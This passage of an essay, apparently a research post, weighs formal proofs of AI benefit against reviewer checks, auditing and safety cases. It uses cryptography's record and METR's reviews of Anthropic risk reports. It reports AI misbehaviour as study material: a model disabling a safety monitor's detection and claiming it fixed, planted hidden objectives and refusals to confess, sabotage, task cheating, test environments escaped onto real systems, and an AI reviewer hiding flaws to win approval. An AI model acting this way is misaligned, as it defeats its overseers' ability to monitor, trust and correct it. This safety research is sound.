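The term (1 − *q*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* reviewers miss an existing flaw. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3, so the formalisation is probably wrong to begin with and any single reviewer will probably miss a flaw. If ten reviewers find no flaw, confidence that the formalisation is correct still rises to about 0.90, and if twenty find none, it rises to about 0.997.

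Those figures depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is about the reviewers' skill. If *q* is only 0.05, ten failed attempts leave confidence at about 0.29, and it takes 70 to reach 0.90. The second is that every flaw is visible to at least one reviewer. Suppose instead that if a flaw exists, there is a 0.1 chance that it is of a kind no reviewer can see.

| Reviewers who found nothing | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.3, with a 0.1 chance that the flaw is invisible |
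|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 100 | Above 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

With enough weak reviewers, confidence eventually becomes high, but when reviewers share a blind spot, as in the last column, it stays limited however many there are. Before the review, the odds that the formalisation is sound are 1 to 4. A sound formalisation always survives, and a flawed one survives at least one time in ten, so survival can improve the odds by at most a factor of ten, to 10 to 4, which is a probability of about 0.71.

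If *s* stays at 0.2, confidence could reach 0.99 only if the chance that a flaw is invisible were below about 1 in 400. Better drafting would also help, since raising *s* to 0.5 would put the ceiling at about 0.91. But once twenty people have looked for flaws, another eighty who think the same way would add almost nothing, and the organisers would do better to find one person who thinks differently.

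The model also assumes that the formalisation stays the same. In practice, the writers repair it when somebody finds a flaw, and nobody has yet tried and failed to break the repaired version. Earlier failed attempts to find flaws are still some evidence about the parts that didn't change. However, a repair can create a flaw in how the parts fit together, and a definition that has already needed ten repairs will probably need another.

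Doubt about the formalisation also limits how low a risk we can claim from a proof. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the specification or the world model is wrong, and a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the proven bound. Lowering that bound to one in a trillion would barely change the overall chance.

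### Blind spots that reviewers share

Reviewers' failures can be correlated even if the reviewers never meet or copy each other, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose any flaw in a definition is equally likely to be fairly easy to find, with *q* at 0.3, or hard, with *q* at 0.05, and nobody knows which. The average chance of finding it is 0.175. If *q* were known to be 0.175, ten failures would raise confidence in the definition from 0.2 to 0.63. When *q* is uncertain, they raise it only to 0.44, because each failure is also evidence that any flaw is the hard kind, which the next reviewer will probably miss too.

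Shared training and documents make this worse. Reviewers who learned the field from the same textbooks tend to ask the same questions. If they all read the same English explanation before the formula, they may all read that explanation's meaning into the formula.

Correlation between reviewers can also make a review look more complete than it is. Suppose two people review a long specification separately, and one finds 10 flaws while the other finds 8. If 4 flaws are on both lists, the second reviewer caught 40% of the first one's. If the second reviewer's 8 flaws are also about 40% of the total, the specification has about 20. The two have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. But if both tend to notice the same things, perhaps 7 flaws are on both lists. The same calculation then gives a total of about 11, the number they have already found, which suggests that none remain even if both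 reviewers missed many.

None of this shows how common invisible flaws are. The best available evidence on that comes from a field where researchers have spent decades trying to define a vague but valuable property, and many clever people have tried to prove their definitions wrong.

### The record of provable security

In cryptography, provable security means defining security formally and proving that a scheme meets the definition under stated assumptions. The proof is usually a reduction, which shows that anyone able to break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard.

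*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early case. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting messages in his system without the key was as hard as factoring a very large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice could break the system much more easily. Rabin's theorem was correct, but it covered a weaker attacker than the system might face.

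Even a concept as basic as secure encryption is easy to define badly. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) gives examples that Goldreich says are based on real stories. One definition requires that nobody can work out the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets this requirement. Another definition requires that nobody can recover the whole message from its encrypted form. A scheme that encrypts only the second half of each message meets this one, even though anyone can read the first half. Both definitions have the same flaw as a specification of sorting that allows a program to return an empty list. Researchers built schemes and proved that they met such definitions, but the schemes were later broken.

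Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into a description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker, a set of assumptions and the proof itself, and survey serious failures in all four.

#### A proof with a mistake in it

In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a type of digital signature called OMS, with a proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. The security proof relied on a new mathematical problem being hard, and a four-page proof that it was hard contained an error that reviewers had missed. Proof-checking software should prevent this kind of failure, at least when someone takes the trouble to write the proof in a form the software can check.

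#### A proof about a slightly different protocol

The Bluetooth case is more worrying, because checking the proof by machine wouldn't have helped. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other the *x* and *y* coordinates of a point on a curve, and they use these points to agree on a secret key. Because an intruder between the devices might replace the points, each device also computes a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two numbers match.

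In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this procedure is secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. Real devices compute the six digits from the *x* coordinates only, so the displays still match if an intruder leaves each *x* alone and changes each *y* to zero. A device then computes a key of zero whenever its secret random number is even. Both devices' numbers are even a quarter of the time, and in those cases the intruder knows the key.

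Lindell's proof treated each point as a single abstract object and computed the six-digit number from the whole object. In that version, the displays would differ in all but about one case in a million. The model did not match the machine, but the security property was reasonable, so this was not a specification error in the sense used in earlier sections. The mismatch was about as small as it could be, yet it took nine years for anyone to publish an attack, even though the technology's annual shipments equal about half the world's population.

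#### A property that left out what attackers could see

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In its older versions, the sender padded each message to a fixed length and attached a tag showing whether anyone had tampered with it. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk used a model without padding to prove that the way TLS combined the tag with encryption was secure. In 2003 other researchers showed that an attacker could send altered copies of an intercepted message and time how long the recipient took to reject each one. The timing revealed whether the padding or the tag was wrong, which let the attacker recover some of the text.

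TLS 1.1 removed most of the timing difference, and people thought the rest was too small to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved TLS 1.1 secure, provided that a rejection doesn't reveal its cause, and warned that the proof might not apply otherwise. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson used the remaining timing difference to attack TLS 1.1.

In that last round, the exact statement was somewhat useful even though it was not true of real systems. It specified the condition that had to hold, so anyone looking for an attack knew where to start. Paterson worked on both the proof and the attack, which suggests that people who write a definition can sometimes be among its best critics.

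| What researchers had proved | What was wrong | Proof | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of OMS signatures | An error in the proof | 2007 | 2009 |
| Security of TLS 1.0 encryption | The model had no padding | 2001 | 2003 |
| Security of TLS 1.1 encryption | Rejections revealed their cause | 2011 | 2013 |
| Security of Bluetooth pairing | The model used whole points, the devices only *x* | 2009 | 2018 |

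The range of two to nine years understates how long flaws can take to appear, because it covers only flaws that somebody has found and so leaves out the ones that take longest.

The whole field can also overlook the same kind of flaw. Koblitz and Menezes note that side-channel attacks, which exploit physical clues such as timing or power consumption, have been important since at least the 1940s. Nobody seriously tried to include them in a formal model of security until the 2000s. Cryptographers knew about these attacks throughout but didn't check definitions against them, so even thousands of readings of a definition were very weak evidence that it was free of this kind of flaw.

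#### Definitions that outlive their purpose

A definition can also become wrong without its text changing. The standard definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984. It requires, roughly, that nobody can forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on messages of their own choosing. At the time, people thought of digital signatures as better versions of handwritten ones, and nobody worried about someone claiming another person's signature as their own.

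Some signature schemes that meet the 1984 definition let one person claim another's signature. Suppose players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers, and Alice wins. Before she collects, Bob can construct his own key under which her signature on the winning number verifies as his, and then claim the prize.

In 2015, someone discovered an attack of this kind on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, a popular service that issues the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. The attack would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any website. The developers fixed the protocol before deploying it. This is the clearest case in the record of review working as hoped in premise 3, and it worked because there was a draft to attack and time to change it. To review a definition of benefit this early, reviewers would have to imagine uses of AI that don't exist yet.

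### What the two sides in cryptography agree on

Goldreich disagrees sharply with Koblitz and Menezes about proofs. In a 2006 reply to one of their articles, he called its claims "utterly wrong". He argues that a designer's intuition is worth very little, because an attacker acts after the design is finished and deliberately does what the designer didn't expect. Designers must therefore rely only on clear definitions and rigorous deductions, in his view. He adds that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and proofs.

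Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs are useful. Writers of a proof have to be precise, the result rules out certain attacks, and an obstacle in the proof can point to a weakness in the design. But they dislike the word "proof" and prefer "argument", because people are more inclined to question an argument. A claimed proof can give practitioners a false sense of security and discourage others from looking further, since the matter seems closed.

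If that is right, a proof of benefit could reduce the *n* in the formula above just when it matters. Koblitz and Menezes also describe why competent researchers have little incentive to attack the assumptions behind a proof. A researcher who spends a year defeating some unusual assumption may find that the scheme is still unbroken, and its promoters can publish a new proof with a slightly different assumption.

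Neither side says how often "provably secure" schemes fail. Koblitz and Menezes collect dozens of failures without counting the schemes that survived, and Goldreich gives no figures for his comparison with intuition. But both accept that inadequate definitions caused many of the failures. Goldreich says that when earlier schemes failed, people blamed the proofs although the definitions were at fault. Because the two sides are opponents, their agreement on this is stronger evidence than agreement between allies would be, and it supports the view that the definition deserves at least as much scrutiny as the proof.

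Goldreich's essay also names two areas where rigorous analysis cannot apply and intuition has to rule: the basic assumptions of a discipline and the question of what people want. Cryptography can take for granted that people want privacy, but a definition of "beneficial" has to spell out what people want. So even on Goldreich's account, the central part of that definition would rest on intuition, though he doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

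For several reasons, one could not expect formal definitions of benefit to match cryptography's record. An attack on a protocol is easy to confirm because anyone can run it, whereas a supposed counterexample to a definition of benefit may only start an argument about ethics. Thieves and spies look for flaws in protocols without having to be recruited. When a protocol fails, engineers can usually issue a new one, as they did several times with TLS.

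A writer on AI safety with experience of provable security has suggested that proofs of an algorithm's correctness seem to fail less often than proofs of security, probably because algorithms are easier to test and correctness is easier to formalise. An AI's friendliness to humans looks harder to test and formalise than security. More than a decade later, the same writer still saw no reason for optimism, since cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler ideas.

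In a 2013 post, MIRI agrees that friendliness seems much harder to specify than security, because it involves a good deal of philosophy, which humans do badly. MIRI still claims that without a proof a design "definitely won't work", much as Yudkowsky had in 2012, but gives little argument for "definitely". The notes to the post also suggest that the proofs would cover only an AI's internal structure, and possibly only its top layer of control, which is narrower than a proof of benefit.

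### Whether "only" is right

Besides reading a formal statement for flaws, people can check it in at least four other ways, and each deserves a fair test.

People can test a definition by trying to prove consequences they expect it to have. For example, one definition of encryption requires only that nobody can recover the whole message. A reviewer would expect this to imply that nobody can read the first half. The reviewer tries to prove it, fails, and in working out why, finds that a scheme that encrypts only the second half meets the definition. If the proof had succeeded, the reviewer would have had a reason to trust the definition that didn't depend on anybody's failure to notice something. Software can check such proofs. It can also check that at least one system meets the definition, which rules out requirements that contradict each other. But a person has to think of the consequence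 first, because these checks don't reveal that the first half of the message matters.

They can also write two definitions separately and compare them. Suppose each team has a 0.2 chance of being right, independently of the other, and that two wrong definitions turn out to be equivalent with probability *r*. If software then proves the two definitions equivalent, the chance that both are right is

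0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64*r*).

Agreement raises confidence from 0.2 to 0.86 if *r* is 0.01, but only to 0.38 if *r* is 0.1. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely the teams are to make the same mistake. Two teams defining digital signatures in 1984 would both have had handwritten signatures in mind, which makes a shared mistake more likely. De Millo and colleagues similarly argued that proving a program matches its specification has value only if people derived the two independently, and that in real projects they keep adjusting each to fit the other.

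The most impressive success of this method comes from outside software engineering. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published very different definitions of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules, and Turing showed that both cover exactly the same calculations. Nobody can prove that either definition matches the informal idea, but almost every computer scientist accepts that they do, partly because two such different definitions agreed. However, the informal idea of calculation was unusually clear, and no two proposed definitions of "beneficial" have come close to agreeing.

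A machine can search for counterexamples. In a comment on Lipton's essay, a reader quotes a study of CompCert, a compiler whose central part has a machine-checked proof. The researchers generated random programs, ran them through several compilers and looked for disagreements. They found bugs in every compiler they tried, but after about six CPU-years they had found no case of the verified part of CompCert producing wrong code.

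That failure to find flaws is much stronger evidence than most, because the same search had found flaws in all the other compilers. In the model's terms, the researchers had good evidence that *q* was high. The result supports both the specification and the proof, since a mistaken specification would probably have made CompCert disagree with the other compilers. For a definition of benefit, we have nothing equivalent to compare against. A machine could still list the strangest outcomes that satisfy a definition and leave people to judge them, as with the plan that passes despite an almost even chance of losing everything.

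Finally, people can test a definition by using it. De Millo and colleagues observe that engineers trust the equations for stress in materials because bridges stand. Use is a powerful check, and it reveals problems that nobody imagined. But a proof about a powerful AI system is meant to come before anyone switches the system on, so it can't rely on this check. Definitions could be tried on weaker systems first, but the flaws that go unnoticed might be the ones that appear only with stronger systems.

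Premise 3 is therefore false if it refers only to researchers reading a definition and finding nothing wrong, since that is one source of confidence among several. It holds up quite well if it includes all of these checks, because the same formula applies to each: a check that finds no flaw justifies trust to the extent that it would have exposed one. A check is most valuable when it can catch flaws that earlier checks would miss, so ten different kinds of check are likely to be worth more than ten careful readers.

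### Whether AI reviewers add independence

AI reviewers would be cheap and would read the dull parts without tiring, which removes one of the main worries of 1979. They can also catch mistakes that people miss, at least sometimes. The AI audits of the *Annals* formalisations found some that specialists had missed.

Suppose AI reviewers could eventually find half of the flaws that are invisible to people. In the example above, the ceiling on confidence would rise from 0.71 to 0.83, which no number of extra human reviewers could achieve. If the AI reviewers miss the same flaws as people, the ceiling stays at 0.71.

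Running one model a thousand times is not equivalent to asking a thousand reviewers, because repetition helps find flaws that the model detects occasionally but not flaws that it never detects. Models from different companies may well miss some of the same flaws, because they are trained on much of the same text. For example, many definitions of security in the cryptography papers of the 1990s ignored side channels. A model trained on those papers might have identified this omission, but nothing in the definitions would have prompted it to.

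Researchers could measure some of this by planting errors in formal statements and recording which reviewers catch which ones. If people and AI systems catch largely different errors, it is worth using both. Somebody has to think of each error before planting it, so the test estimates *q* fairly well but provides much less evidence about flaws that nobody has imagined.

An AI reviewer might also not want a flaw to come to light. Human reviewers can have the same motive, but it is harder to rule out in an AI. A system that expected to be approved under the definition, or a close copy of that system, could have a reason to leave a convenient gap in place. Its failure to report a flaw would then be no evidence that the definition is flawless, however capable the system was. The motive matters less when an AI does report a flaw, because it can supply a counterexample with a machine-checked proof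 that the definition allows it, and people need only judge whether the outcome is bad. They have no comparable way to check a report that there are no flaws.

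## Reviewing the design directly

Premise 4 of the argument in the 2019 thread is that the researchers who might examine a formal statement of "beneficial" could examine the AI design instead. In such an informal design review, competent people search the design for flaws by reasoning, without a formal statement of what counts as a flaw.

Sorting shows how review differs from testing and from proof. Suppose a sorting program stores the numbers in a container that keeps only one copy of each. A tester who runs it on 3, 1, 2 gets the right answer, and will discover the fault only with a list that repeats a number. A verifier will catch the fault if the specification requires the output to be a reordering of the input, but will approve the program if the specification requires only that the output be in order. A reviewer reading the code may see the container and realise that repeated numbers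 will disappear, without needing a specification or a lucky choice of list. But a reviewer may also overlook that line, and one who finds no fault can't say which lists the program handles correctly.

In practice people mix the methods. A reviewer who suspects the container will probably run the program on 2, 2 to make sure.

### What there is to review

A sorting program's code determines what it does, but most parts of a trained model's design describe how people made the model rather than how it will behave.

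| Part of the design | What a reviewer might look for |
|---|---|
| Objective | Ways to score well without doing what the developers want |
| Training data | Examples of bad behaviour, or wrong answers marked as right |
| Training procedure | Tasks that reward deceit or the pursuit of power |
| Weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Internal signs of knowledge or goals that the model doesn't reveal |
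| Surrounding software | Gaps in the sealed environment, or monitors that the model could disable |
| Deployment plan | Users or permissions that the developers' safety argument doesn't allow for |

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined several of these parts in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had run an automated scan of its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model earns rewards during training, to see whether they encouraged power-seeking. The scan had failed on 4% of the environments. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which reassured METR considerably, though METR still wanted the scan to check more explicitly what each task's scoring rewarded. On deployment, METR noticed that the report's argument for future models depended partly on no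 other major AI developer using Claude at scale, and thought Anthropic should list this as an assumption.

Reasoning can find flaws like these, but the weights are much harder to review. A model such as Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them, and no programmer chose any of them for a purpose a reviewer could look up. A reviewer has to work out how the model will behave from its training or by experimenting on it.

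Inferring a model's goals from its training is unreliable. Anthropic argued that its training gave Claude Opus 4.6 no significant incentive to develop dangerous goals, and focused on reinforcement learning as their most likely source. METR replied that such goals could plausibly also arise in other training stages, when a model learns from large amounts of text or imitates examples. Anthropic also pointed to the model's similarity to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but METR thought the changes in scale and training were too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong assurance about the newer one.

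Models have also surprised their own developers. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after seeing kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI's explanation is that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A reviewer would have had to think of the particular failures beforehand, even though this explanation seems obvious in hindsight.

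People who review a trained model usually end up experimenting on it, which brings review close to testing. Researchers call this alignment auditing when the aim is to find hidden or unintended behaviour. Unlike an ordinary tester, an auditor does not know which behaviour to test for.

### How often auditors find a planted flaw

Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has, so researchers plant one and see whether auditors can find it. In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams detected a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites this result alongside a less encouraging 2025 game, in which auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their outputs alone.

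Four teams are too few to give a detection rate, and people can't play again once they know the answer. AI agents can be run repeatedly, and in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the most useful tool, in which another AI model writes many varied openings for the target to continue.

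Results varied widely around the averages. Using chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it found that scepticism in 1 of 16 runs.

Repeating the audit would help little with a behaviour that hard to find, since ten independent runs would still miss it about 52% of the time. A tool that interprets a model's internal activity helped far more with the model that disliked regulation, raising the agent's score to 8 of 16. Some other tools raised it to 14 or 15.

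No tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised in training for confessing it. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and the best tool beat plain chat by no more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent could easily check a good guess about a model's hidden behaviour, but it often failed to think of one. Extra evidence sometimes made it perform worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it conversations produced by another auditing system, whose standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, its success rate fell to 30.9%. Agents that read that system's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as before, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. In another case, a tool detected signs of programming competitions inside a model whose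 hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to programming problems. The agent saw this clue but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These figures are hard to convert into *d*, the confidence that reviewers could reach by examining a design. The task was easier than a real audit in some ways. There was always something to find, nine wrong guesses carried no penalty, and a behaviour researchers deliberately added may leave clearer traces than one that emerges by itself. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and stronger agents would probably do better. The results do show that an audit that finds nothing can mean very different things depending on how the model acquired its flaw, which a real auditor may not know.

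### An audit that could raise false alarms

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. They also included two harmless versions without the sabotage training, so their auditor could be wrong by seeing a flaw that wasn't there.

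An automated agent ran the five models through hundreds of scenarios. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two, although those two had also done some things he would have followed up in a real audit.

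The agent would have caught only one of the three by itself. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two and usually noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it left the sabotage out of its overall reports. Their average scores were also close to those of the harmless models, which sometimes misbehaved too. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. In one of the experiment's transcripts, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

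Five correct answers are encouraging, but an auditor with 80% accuracy on each model would still get all five right about a third of the time. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model would be harder to catch if it concealed its sabotage or behaved well whenever it recognised an audit.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

Anthropic has published reports arguing that its models pose little risk, and METR has reviewed some of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report is more useful here because METR rated each claim in the argument. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and answered more than two dozen questions.

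METR agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15 claims it rated, including the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR's two main objections were that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and that Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of employees to show what the model could not do on its own.

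A second review covered the risk that the same model, or a less capable one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about this risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

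Outside reviewers can find real faults, such as a miscounted answer or a missing assumption. But nobody planted errors in Anthropic's reports, so we can't tell from these reviews what share of the faults METR found.

They also relied partly on how the model had behaved in use. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a released model, but it isn't available to someone deciding whether to switch on a powerful system for the first time.

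### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is among the papers now examining how to write them for advanced AI.

The writer starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A reviewer can then check the evidence and whether the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Anthropic's sabotage report has roughly this form. It considers eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and argues that each adds little risk. The total risk is then low if the eight cover everything important and their small risks don't add up to a large one. METR rated this inference from the individual risks to the total separately and accepted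 it.

This gives informal review some of the rigour of a proof. Readers can challenge each step, but the claims are in ordinary language, and readers have to judge whether they are true.

Some safety cases work by listing doubts and trying to eliminate them. Take the claim that a model under test can't reach the internet, supported by the engineers' statement that they sealed its environment. The writer would list reasons why this might not be good enough:

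- The claim may simply be false, because a machine has a connection that nobody closed.
- The evidence may be bad, because the engineers were describing an earlier version of the environment.
- The evidence may be true but insufficient, because the sealed environment exchanges data with a service that is itself online.

Engineers could eliminate the first doubt by trying every connection, the second by checking the version, and the third by tracing what each service can reach. Any doubt they can't eliminate stays in the document for readers to see. Removing two of the three doesn't make the claim two-thirds certain, since the remaining doubt could be the one that matters. The list also contains only doubts that somebody has thought of.

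### Arguing towards the desired conclusion

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft had been declared safe in a safety case drawn up in 2004 and 2005.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, severely criticised that document and many other military safety cases. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called such documents "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. The Nimrod's safety case left 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, not properly closed or mitigated. It also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where the fire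 started. The manufacturers had written it without help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's explanation that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. METR reasons similarly when it appeals to several weeks of public use, but it is much more careful, since it says openly how this evidence affects its conclusion. A good record can still mislead when conditions change, as they did for the Nimrods, which were ageing and flying more demanding missions. AI developers likewise keep giving their models longer tasks and more access.

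Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were invaluable. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", keep them short, and have the regulator and the armed services write them instead of industry, with a major role for the crews and maintainers. Like the safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, he thought authors should argue that the risks are controlled rather than that the system is safe. Kelly had separately warned that a safety case needs someone skilled at challenging its assumptions as well as someone to write it.

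These remedies are harder to apply to AI. The armed services operated an aircraft that others had built, whereas an AI developer often builds the model, operates it and writes the case for its safety. That makes the outside challenger more important. But the same speech describes earlier complaints that railway auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. METR's reviews examine the argument itself, at least when the developer provides enough access.

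Another criticism, from the system safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is that regulated companies had often pushed for rules of this kind. Wilkinson, responding to her paper, said that complying with safety case requirements was neither cheap nor easy, and made companies take much more responsibility for managing risk. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that companies wanted an easy option, but it doesn't show that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan et al. (2016) mention studies, one of them Leveson's, that found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators. Without such evidence, the argument for safety cases rests mostly on the plausible idea that people reason better when they have to write their reasons down.

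### OpenAI's proposal

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training its most advanced models. In July, its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that matching the rigour of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult, because AI systems become more complex in new ways at each level of capability. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model inside or outside the company.

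Several of the recommended practices are forms of design review, such as checking training data by hand as well as with AI agents, and using partly trained models to attack the sealed environments and find gaps. OpenAI also recommended tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested and setting a rate above which further progress would be blocked. This turns one of METR's vaguer worries about Opus 4.6 into a pass-or-fail criterion, although somebody still has to choose the rate.

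By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had gone further by introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. If the company both writes and judges the safety case, Haddon-Cave's complaint about self-fulfilling prophecies applies fully, particularly when delaying a release costs money.

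### A fault that neither side noticed

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar events in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The instructions for these tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment had misunderstood each other. Neither company had noticed, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Claude mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise, so it shared its testers' mistaken assumption. One model kept going after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped.

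"This machine has no internet access" is an exact claim that an engineer can check without reading weights, so the difficulty of reading weights had nothing to do with this fault. Anthropic says it could have found the problem by carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand, or by looking more closely at the records of the runs. Its staff found all three incidents within two days once they knew what to look for, so here, as with the auditing agents, checking for the problem was much easier than suspecting it in the first place.

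### No agreed standard for a flaw

Without an exact definition of a flaw, reviewers can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. METR complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would suggest dangerous goals. Both organisations knew that Opus 4.6 sometimes cheated on tasks. METR took this as weak evidence that some misaligned goals were present, and as a reason to doubt that the assessment had found everything. Anthropic was more confident. More examples of cheating might not have settled the disagreement, because neither side had said in advance how many would be cause for concern.

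Agreement can be more dangerous, because it may come from an assumption that nobody thinks to question. Everyone involved in the Nimrod's safety case could agree that the aircraft was safe, and two companies could agree that a network was sealed. Formalisation might not have helped with the network, since the same people would probably have written "no internet access" into the world model. But they would have stated it there as an assumption, which would give someone a reason to test the connection. Informal reviewers can list their assumptions too, but their method doesn't require it, and they may leave out the ones that seem obvious.

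## Proving or testing narrower properties

A machine's lack of internet access is a narrower property because engineers can state exactly what it means and check it by trying every connection. Premise 4 of the argument in the 2019 thread relies on such properties, because researchers reviewing an AI design directly would also prove or test any property they could state this clearly.

A property is easiest to prove or test when its statement uses few terms, it concerns a bounded environment, and the people relying on it accept its definition. "Sorted" meets all three conditions because it needs only the ideas of order and counting, its environment is a list of numbers, and anyone who wants a sorted list can read the definition and agree with it. "Beneficial" falls well short of all three. Many properties are somewhere in between, and some seem narrow but contain a word that is hard to define.

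### Stable self-modification

The builders of an AI system that can rewrite its own program would want each new version to keep the original goal. Researchers say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them, by analogy with a tile pattern that repeats across a floor. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on logical proofs.

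The property is narrow because it concerns only whether an AI's goal survives when the AI rewrites itself, and because the rewriting happens inside a computer chip, where the same instruction almost always has the same effect. Yudkowsky wrote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that he wanted something like proof because an AI might rewrite itself a great many times, and small independent risks accumulate. If each of a million rewrites has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk of no more than about one in 100 million per rewrite, and nobody could establish that by testing each new version.

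A million proofs from the same axioms don't accumulate risk in this way. If the axioms are true, all the proofs hold, and if an axiom is false, many proofs may fail together. So the builders' doubt about all the rewrites is a single doubt about the axioms.

Yudkowsky did not think that proving an AI's goal stable would guarantee safety, and he suggested proof only for certain kinds of self-modification, at some stages of development. A proof of stability doesn't show that the goal is good. An AI with the goal of filling the universe with pictures of smiles would be more dangerous if it could preserve that goal flawlessly.

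#### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Let *T* be the system of axioms and rules in which the AI writes its proofs. The AI takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster copy of itself that follows the same rule, and would like to reason as follows.

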